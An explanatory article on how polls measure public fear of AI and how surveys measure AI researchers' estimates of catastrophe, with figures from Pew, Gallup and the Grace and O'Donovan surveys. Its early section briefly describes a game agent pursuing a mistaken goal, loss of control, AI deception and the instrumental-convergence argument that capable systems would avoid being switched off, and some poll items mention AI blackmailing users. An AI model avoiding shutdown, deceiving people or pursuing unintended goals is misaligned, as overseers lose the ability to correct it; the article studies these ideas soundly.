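# Public fear of artificial intelligence and the judgement of researchers

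## How fear, concern and expert judgement are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which normally take human intelligence, such as writing text or recognising faces. Public fear of AI here means worry about it, as measured by polls, among people with no special knowledge of the subject. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has tracked this worry in the United States since 2021. Separate surveys cover AI researchers, the people who publish on AI or build it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third in a series of these surveys that began in 2016. Most people in many countries say that AI worries them, while most researchers expect it to do good. Yet researchers often put higher odds on a serious AI disaster than the public does.

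The gap between the public's and researchers' views of AI is partly a real difference of judgement. It also comes partly from the word "worry", which can mean a feeling, an estimate of probability, a priority or a wish for a certain policy. Most survey questions measure only one of these.

### The dangers and their names

Arguments about disaster mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. A poll question about AI "in daily life" covers far more, including a bank's chatbot.

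*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The report is a review of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Its definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, so a system can suit its developer and still be misaligned with its users. In one of the report's examples, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that only resembled the intended one.

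Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them. Neither form requires a conscious machine, and nor does "deception", which Bengio and colleagues use to mean only outputs that systematically produce false beliefs in others.

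Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for example in fraud or cyberattacks. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. The two can overlap, since someone who used AI to design a pathogen would be misusing it and could create an existential risk. A system that nobody could stop would not necessarily pose an existential risk, because it might only destroy a company's records.

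### Four meanings of worry

Pew has long asked American adults which is stronger, their excitement or their concern, when they think about the growing use of AI in everyday life. They can also answer that they feel both equally. In June 2026, 52% chose "more concerned". The question compares the two feelings but doesn't measure their strength, so a person with mild unease and no enthusiasm gives the same answer as a person who is terrified. "Equally" is even harder to interpret, because it fits both people with great hopes and great fears and people who hardly care.

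Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the percentage chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answer doesn't measure how the respondent feels. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to this approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?* because they think it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides researchers' uncertainty and disagreement. Their objection is a good reason to distrust the precision of the answers, since "5%" may be a careful estimate or may just mean "small, but not zero". It is a weaker reason to stop asking, because anyone who thinks extinction is too unlikely to prepare for has already made a rough estimate.

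One survey measured researchers' top concern by asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and regards AI-assisted fraud as certain may well answer "fraud", and the survey would not record the 10% estimate. Although 3% of the researchers named existential risk, the other 97% did not necessarily dismiss it.

Some questions combine the probability of a harm with its severity, as the usual technical definition of risk does. Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios, such as false information and worsened inequality, and asked how much concern each one deserved. They concede that a high rating, such as "extreme concern", may mean that the respondent considers the scenario likely, disastrous or both.

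Some survey questions measure policy preferences instead. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that beats the best human scientists at research, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible". Fear shapes the answers, but so do trust in government and guesses about what rival countries would do. A person can be very afraid of AI and still oppose a pause because they think only the careful would observe it.

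### Marta and Henrik

Marta and Henrik are two invented people. Marta keeps the accounts of a haulage firm and dislikes AI. Her bank has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot, and her employer is trying out software that does half her job. She thinks the idea of AI wiping out humanity belongs in films and puts the chance at one in ten thousand. Henrik trains language models at a university and enjoys it. He gives a 70% chance that advanced AI turns out well for humanity, 25% that it makes little difference, and 5% that it ends in extinction.

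| Measure | Marta | Henrik | Who looks more afraid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Marta |
| Probability of extinction | 0.01% | 5% | Henrik, by a factor of 500 |
| Priority | Losing her job | Loss of control | Depends on which harm one counts |
| Policy wish | Slower progress | Present speed, compulsory safety tests | Marta, on speed |

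The priority question has people rank harms but doesn't measure how much each harm worries them, so it can't show which person is more worried. A researcher counting mentions of existential danger would pick out Henrik, and one counting mentions of jobs would pick out Marta. The policy row is almost as unreliable, because both would say yes if a pollster asked only whether the government should regulate AI more strictly.

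Marta and Henrik are both being consistent. Marta's dislike comes from harms that she thinks are likely even without a catastrophe, and the feeling question is about daily life anyway. Henrik thinks a good outcome is the most probable one, which leaves room for a small chance of a terrible one. This is common among optimistic researchers. Of those whom Grace and colleagues classed as net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

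Whether Henrik should want advanced AI depends on how good or bad he thinks each outcome would be, as well as how likely he thinks it is. Suppose the good outcome counts as +1, the indifferent one as 0 and extinction as −L, where L is how many times worse extinction is than the good outcome is good. The expected value is then 0.70 − 0.05 × L, which is positive when L is below 14 and negative when L is above 14. A colleague who agrees with all of Henrik's probabilities, but thinks extinction is a hundred times as bad as success is good, has a consistent reason to ask for a halt.

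### Who counts as an expert

Surveys differ in whom they count as an AI expert. When Pew set out to compare experts with the public, it found "no definitive source of who is an AI expert", its researcher Giancarlo Pasquini told Communications of the ACM for the article *What Do You Think About AI?* Pew chose authors and presenters at AI-related conferences, including people who work on the business, social and ethical sides of the subject. Grace and colleagues wrote to authors at six technical venues. O'Donovan and colleagues drew authors from an online archive of papers, which brought in scientists from other fields who only apply AI tools.

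Researchers who publish machine-learning papers know how people build models and where the models fail. But many have spent their careers on one problem, such as computer vision, and know little about the literature on AI catastrophe. To test this, Field asked 111 experts about "instrumental convergence", the argument that capable systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

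AI safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from AI systems, know that argument well. In the same survey they were weaker on some standard machine-learning concepts, though the sample included only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme. They also often entered the field because they were already worried, and their careers depend on the danger being worth studying.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms agree more often than others that the public worries too much about AI. This could be because they earn their living from the technology, or because they know it better, as company staff can see the newest models before anyone else. The survey cannot separate these two explanations.

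Economists are the natural authorities on jobs. Bengio and colleagues trace part of the disagreement among them to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. That is partly a technical question, so economists have to rely on other people's answers. Policy specialists know what laws and agencies can do, but they too usually take their forecasts of the technology from others.

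None of these groups has special training in prediction. Superforecasters do have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, but most of them do not work on AI.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the Grace survey had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers at those conferences may well rank the dangers differently.

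### Samples, averages and wording

A random sample gives every member of a population a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel from home addresses drawn at random across the United States, then weights the answers so that the panel matches the adult population. The June 2026 poll had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. If Pew repeated the poll many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within that distance of the figure for the whole population. A rise of two points from one year to the next may therefore be due to chance, and the margin does not account for errors caused by badly worded questions.

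Nobody has a complete list of AI experts, or knows the make-up of the group well enough to weight survey results to match it. Survey samples are therefore largely self-selected. Grace and colleagues offered $50 and got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 who began the survey, but their analysis uses 4,260 responses.

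A low response rate biases a survey only if people's willingness to reply is related to their opinions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI, and 30% of the worried reply but only 10% of the rest. The survey then collects 30 worried answers and 90 others, so 25% of respondents are very worried, compared with 10% of all the researchers. To guard against this, Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague about the subject. They also looked for signs of such bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Such checks are reassuring, but they cannot show what the people who didn't reply think.

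The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five researchers put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. The main extinction question in the survey by Grace and colleagues produced almost the same figures, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A journalist can honestly quote either figure, but the mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high odds.

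Closed questions offer a list of answers, and open questions let respondents use their own words. A list makes answers easy to count and compare, but it can also prompt people. Someone who had never thought about cybercrime may tick it because it is listed. Open questions avoid this prompting but make the analyst's job harder. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 open answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each. They kept "existential risk" separate from "alignment and control" and from "disempowerment". If an analyst had merged the three, the same answers would have produced a larger reported share of researchers worried about catastrophe.

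Small changes in wording can also change forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance of reaching it by a given year. The estimated date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second.

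### Why "public" and "informed" are not opposites

Informed concern is worry based on a stated mechanism, evidence or technical knowledge, whoever holds it. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in Communications of the ACM that people hold nuanced views of what AI may do to society without needing the technical detail. This disputes the "deficit model", an assumption researchers often make that the public distrusts AI because it knows too little about it. In the survey Modhvadia worked on, Black and Asian people in Britain were more concerned than others about facial recognition in policing. The tool affects minorities disproportionately, and people can know this without knowing how a neural network works.

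Experts can be careless too. Field asked experts whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of those who knew the research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. This does not show that reading the research changed anyone's mind, since people who already worry are more likely to read it. Still, an expert who relies on the off switch without knowing the argument against it is guessing, even if the switch turns out to work. So is an expert who predicts doom but cannot describe how it would happen.

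Marta has no special knowledge of AI, so a poll would count her worry about her job as public fear. It is also an informed concern, because she can name the software her employer is testing and the tasks it already does.

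## What opinion polls show about public fear

The share of American adults who worry about AI ranges from about half to four-fifths across polls, mostly because of differences in the questions. The trend is easier to establish because Pew Research Center has asked Americans its question about excitement and concern six times, in almost the same words.

### The trend since 2021

The most recent poll is Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, published in August 2026.

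| Dates of the poll | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points in five years, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the December poll came too early for most people to have tried it. The timing is consistent with chatbots causing the jump but doesn't prove that they did.

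Pew Research Center changed the wording of its question once, but that doesn't explain the jump after December 2022. In 2021 the question was about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which may sound less threatening than "AI in daily life". Pew got almost the same result with the new wording in December 2022.

The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat since 2023, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. In 2021, adults under 30 were the least worried age group, and a quarter were more excited than concerned. By 2026, that figure had fallen to 11%.

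Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) instead measures whether people think AI does more harm than good. The share answering "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew's figure hardly changed while Gallup's fell and recovered. The two questions may measure different things, since a person can be uneasy about AI while conceding that it hasn't yet done much damage. Both series ended about where they were in 2023, but both show a steep rise among the young. In Gallup's polls, 27% of adults under 30 saw more harm than good in 2024 and 47% did in 2026. The sharp rise in fear is therefore mostly limited to young Americans.

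### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in AI development, and pollsters asked about AI repeatedly that month. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

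A majority had already given this answer in February. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said so then, while 19% were satisfied with the pace and 2% wanted it to be faster. Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Leaving out that option seems to push people towards "about right" and "too slow" more than towards "too fast", so the "too fast" answer looks fairly firm. However, the polls were seven months apart, and opinion may have shifted in between.

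About 8 in 10 adults told the AP-NORC pollsters that it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and economic growth. Respondents could rate everything as important without having to choose, so the figure doesn't show what they would give up for human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, comes closer to measuring that trade-off. It reports that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

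Several polls have asked about the possibility that AI could end humanity. The polling company YouGov did so in 2023 and again in a poll for Yahoo (YouGov, 2025). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll by the magazine The Argument, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports one by Politico.

| Date | Poll | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
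| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo | 1,770 adults | Consider it likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Consider it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
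| September 2026 | Politico, in Landymore | Over 2,000 adults | See at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The last column can't be read as a trend, because the polls worded their questions differently. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely, tell Politico that the chance is moderate and tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned. That person would count as fearful in two of the three polls without having changed their mind. Even the two polls that measured likelihood are 26 points apart. Some of the September increase may be real, given the warnings in the news, but these polls can't separate it from the effect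 of the wording.

The 73% also combines the 38% who were "very concerned" with the 35% who were "somewhat concerned". Landymore's headline uses the word "terrified", which fits neither label well. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing development over stopping it, even though most respondents worried that AI models would act on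 their own to harm people. Many people who agree to a pause when it is the only option apparently want something milder.

Party makes less difference to people's fear of destruction than to their views on how fast AI is developing. Politico found at least moderate fear of destruction among 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans agreed that AI is developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reported a wide gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have made speed the more partisan question.

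### Which fears come first

Larger majorities expect job loss than any other harm from AI. In Pew's June 2026 poll, 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more jobs. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, 79% expected fewer jobs. If respondents were thinking hard about dates, the shorter period should have produced the smaller figure. Pew let people answer "not sure", which 14% did, and that may account for part of the difference. But many people are probably answering whether AI takes jobs at all and paying little attention to the time period.

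Worry about misuse is at least as widespread, though pollsters measure it differently. In March, CBS News (2025) asked about AI "being used to create false or misleading information, pictures and videos". Half the respondents were very concerned and another 38% were somewhat concerned. Some had presumably encountered the problem themselves, since 56% of respondents in the Yahoo poll said they had at first mistaken something made by AI for real.

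When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Similarly, in a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race.

A third group of fears concerns what people will lose even if AI works as intended. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* (2025) drew on a July 2025 poll of 1,005 adults that covered curiosity, creativity, decision-making and the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. Pew reports that adults under 30 largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection harder to come by. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 64.4% of respondents at least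 somewhat agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". Better engineering wouldn't obviously calm any of these fears, because a chatbot that never makes a mistake might give its users even less reason to think for themselves or talk to friends.

These results suggest that people worry most about jobs and misuse, then about losing skills and human contact, and least about loss of control. This order is rough because each poll used its own scale. Someone who expects fewer jobs may not be afraid of that, particularly if they have retired.

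Chapman University, in California, compares very different fears on one scale by asking Americans how afraid they are of each item on a long list. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that in the 2026 results, AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, and AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships were both in the top 25. Harm to politics ranked above job loss, which is a good reason not to treat it as settled that job loss is the public's main fear about AI.

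According to Marketplace, fears of AI first reached the top ten in 2026. This may not reflect a surge in fear, because the questions appear to have changed. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) has only one entry under "Artificial Intelligence" in its alphabetical list, about replacing people in the workforce. Neither of the two AI fears that reached the top ten in 2026 is listed there. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. In 2025 the workforce item frightened 49.2% of Americans, while Chapman University found that the tenth-ranked fear frightened 52.7%.

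### What people bring up and what they accept

Nearly all these polls used closed questions, and people raise different concerns when unprompted. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that jobs were his "No. 1 concern" and described self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway he uses. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, then said he didn't know where AI would end up. He is only one man, but his order of concerns is common. In 2021, job loss was already among the top reasons Americans gave Pew for their concern. The Independent's *Anxiety about implications of AI is rapidly in the US* (2026) summarises a Stanford University report that found the public worried mainly about jobs, the economy, elections and relationships, and much less about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

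In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters considered extinction from AI likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Of those who considered extinction likely, about 93% (25% of all voters) did not list AI.

Jain takes this to mean that almost nobody is very concerned. That is possible, as people may make up their answers on the spot and then forget them. But a voter who can't pay the rent may sincerely believe in a distant catastrophe and still put prices first. Others may think that no politician can do anything about it. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI.

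### Outside the United States

American polls are a poor estimate of how worried people are about artificial intelligence worldwide. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed than in the United States, where it stood at 50% in June 2025.

People who feel "equally concerned and excited" about AI are still concerned. In the United States, that group and the "more concerned" group together made up 88% of adults in 2025. A country could have far fewer people in the "more concerned" group and still have a large majority with some worry about AI, though more of its people would also be excited about it.

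### Agreement, wording and shallow opinions

Some respondents agree with almost any statement in a poll, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, majorities agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed" and also that it will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", which is consistent with acquiescence. If a tenth of respondents agree with everything, both majorities are too large, though the two views are compatible and many people may hold both.

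The campaign group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave examples that included developing nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. 63% said yes. A respondent who had only blackmail in mind gave the same answer as one who feared a nuclear bomb. Answering yes also required believing only that dangerous use was possible, so it is a little surprising that 17% said no.

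Polls that ask about concern and excitement separately get different results from polls that ask people to weigh one against the other. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how concerned and how excited they were about AI. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) reports that 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both. Pew's 52% and Quinnipiac's 80% can therefore both be accurate for the same country in the same year.

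Other differences between polls are harder to explain. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March, in which 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reported a July HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters, in which 56% were favourable and 36% unfavourable. The NBC poll left 28% of voters with neither view, against 8% in the HarrisX poll. HarrisX may have pressed undecided voters to choose, which could explain part of the difference but not why the unfavourable share was ten points lower. Voters may have become more favourable between March and July, though the Pew and Gallup results for 2026 give little sign of this.

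Answers on some subjects depend less on how the question is worded. In the Yahoo poll, YouGov asked half the sample a plain question about the demolition of the East Wing of the White House, and showed the other half President Trump's praise of the project before asking. Approval was 26% in both halves, probably because most people had already made up their minds. If views on AI were equally settled, two pollsters asking voters for their general opinion of it should not get results 30 points apart.

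### Worried users

Many people who worry about AI still use it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, in which 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. Half of all respondents said they were worried, as did 48% of those who used AI every day. The online panel was not a random sample, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In an Ipsos poll cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% said that AI products made them nervous, and the same share expected to use AI tools more in future.

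Marketplace reports that people in the Chapman survey who use AI a lot fear it less. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) also found heavy users less negative about AI, but even they were more often negative (34%) than positive (23%). Among light users, 47% were negative and 15% positive. These polls can't show whether using AI reduces worry or whether less worried people are more likely to use it.

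People who use chatbots can still sincerely fear AI. In the Yahoo poll, 58% of adults had tried a chatbot and 85% of those had found chatbots helpful, but those questions were about personal experience, and most of the fears above are about society. A translator may find a chatbot useful and still expect it to ruin the profession. Giving it up would slow the translator down without saving any jobs. Some people also have no choice, since 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said that their job required them to use AI.

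People don't learn much about AI from using it every day either. The Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%, roughly what they would get by guessing on a true-or-false test. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents.

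## What surveys of AI researchers show

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to disagree about catastrophe, mostly because they asked different questions. In October 2023, the median respondent to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad. In mid-2024, about 3% of respondents to a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

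### The two surveys side by side

| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 5–24 October 2023 | 20 June–22 July 2024 |
| People invited | Everyone with a findable address who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year | A random selection of authors who had posted AI papers to an online archive since January 2020 |
| Invitations | 18,459 | 99,516 |
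| Answers analysed | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Question | Probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median of 5% | 3.4% named existential risk |

The London sample is larger and more loosely defined. Three-quarters of its members said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The 2023 sample is closer to the core of machine learning, because its members had published at one of the six venues, where other specialists review papers before they are accepted.

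Grace and colleagues asked about disaster in several ways. For one question, they asked all respondents to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. The median researcher gave 10% to "extremely good" and 5% to "extremely bad" (the example given was extinction). Overall, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

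Each respondent also got one of three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. The median was 5% for the general question, 5% for a version limited to the next hundred years, and 10% for a version about humans being unable to control AI. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and a part can't be more likely than the whole. No individual was inconsistent, since different people answered each version. But random groups of several hundred researchers should roughly agree, so it looks as if describing a route to disaster made disaster seem more likely, and the 5% could easily have been 10% with different wording.

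No single worry dominated the London answers. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk (3.4%) was about as common as the complaint that people use AI where it isn't needed. Among respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

### How both results can hold

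A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still name fraud as the greatest worry, partly because fraud is more immediate. A 5% chance spread evenly over the next hundred years is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, in any one year. The same researcher may be certain that criminals will use AI to defraud people this year.

The two surveys together suggest that many researchers take the danger seriously but worry more about something else. In the 2023 survey, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. In the other survey, about 3% named this kind of outcome as their main worry. If the two samples hold similar views, at least 55% of researchers see a 5% or greater chance of such an outcome but have a different main worry.

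There is a real puzzle left over, though. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction comes to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who ranked worries by multiplying probability by harm would put extinction far ahead of fake news. Most researchers either don't rank their worries like that or don't fully believe their own 5%, and neither survey can show which. (Some may have had disempowerment in mind, which needn't kill anyone.)

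Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, takes the 5% figure at face value. When IT Brew (2024) asked her whether it was good or bad news, she called it "totally bad news". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, published by the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, likewise calls even a 5% chance of killing everyone a cause for "extreme alarm". Jon Marler of the security firm VikingCloud complained to IT Brew that very few people ask what happens to a company's critical information once it goes into an AI platform, a complaint that is compatible with accepting the 5% figure.

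The 2023 survey provides the best evidence that results depend more on the question asked than on who is sampled. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern according to 86% of respondents, and the manipulation of public opinion according to 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. Respondents to this survey gave a median probability of 5% for extinction, but when asked about concern they put false information first, much as respondents in the London sample put misuse and misinformation near the top.

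The London team overstated its result when presenting it to a wider audience. The headline of Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question with "Our survey suggests not", but the team had asked researchers only for their single greatest worry.

### Objections to the 2023 survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that organised the survey, has a long interest in existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues also mention in their criticism.

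Grace answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. In response to the charge of leading people towards doom, she points out that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction in the survey. She also says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias. That is a fair reply about funders, but it doesn't quite meet Dietterich's point, because organisers can choose questions that reflect their interests without pressure from a funder. No respondent had to estimate the probability of AI worsening discrimination, for example.

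The scenario is also vague. "Severe disempowerment" might mean that machines run the world against people's wishes, or that people have comfortably handed over most decisions. Two researchers who both write 5% may be imagining very different futures, and the median combines their answers.

People who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a survey about its future, which could skew the results. Grace points out that the invitation was vague and that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. If the questions on extinction had put off sceptics, many of them should have quit on reaching those questions.

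The remaining possible source of bias is the researchers who never started the survey. Grace thinks that only massive bias among them could explain the result, but a modest difference in response rates would be enough. Suppose that exactly half of all the invited researchers would give extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. For 58% of respondents to give that answer, about 17.5% of that half would have to reply, compared with 12.6% of the other half. With that difference of about five percentage points, the survey could produce its result even if the true median were on the edge of falling below 5%.

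But Grace has a better argument. She looked separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the topic had come up in a few conversations at most. They can hardly have taken the survey because of a long-standing fear of extinction, yet their median was also 5%.

Earlier surveys by other teams help show how much the 5% figure might vary. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019, in which 524 of 2,652 invited machine-learning researchers took part and the median probability given for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%. In another, from 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The exact 5% isn't very robust, but researchers seem to say a few per cent when asked for a number.

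Some respondents who answered exactly 5% may have meant only "almost impossible". That is harder to believe of the 38% who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more, since they could have given a smaller number.

### The same tests applied to the 2024 survey

O'Donovan and colleagues put the London survey's response rate at 7.6%, counting everyone who started it, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Only 5,318 people finished, and the team dropped about a fifth of those after requiring respondents to click "yes" on a consent form. The rate is 4.3% when counting only the answers used, as the 2023 figure of 15% does.

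About 30% of the people who started the London survey didn't finish it. In the 2023 survey, roughly 19% dropped out, including people who looked at the first pages and left without answering. O'Donovan and colleagues concede that some self-selection is likely. They checked whether researchers in Britain differed from the rest but, unlike Grace's team, didn't report a comparison between people who replied and people who didn't.

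The London result, that few researchers put extinction first, would hold under much stronger response bias than the 5% median would. If the researchers who worry most about existential risk were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%, still a small minority.

This finding is more sensitive to how the team sorted the answers. They filed one answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under "disempowerment" instead of existential risk, though it matches the 2023 question almost word for word. Adding that category (1.0%) and "alignment and control" (4.0%) to existential risk gives up to 8.4%, more than jobs and nearly as much as misinformation. The exact total would be a little lower, because one answer could count in several categories.

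Malicious use and misuse could also be merged, since they overlap even more obviously, and together they would reach about 20%. An answer about terrorists using AI to build a virus describes a possible route to extinction, but it might also belong under malicious use. The paper does not report how often two people sorting the same answers would have agreed.

The London team also has a point of view. Its members study the social side of science and technology, and describe their result as "a corrective" to the emphasis on speculative risks in AI safety. This is as much a reason for caution as AI Impacts' interest in existential risk. In the team's favour, it expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's but reported that they were surprisingly close on risks.

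### Who is informed about what

In the 2023 survey, respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This counters the criticism that too many worried people took part, but it also weakens the claim that the 5% is an expert judgement. A specialist in image recognition who can't remember thinking about the subject is making a guess, though it may be a sensible one.

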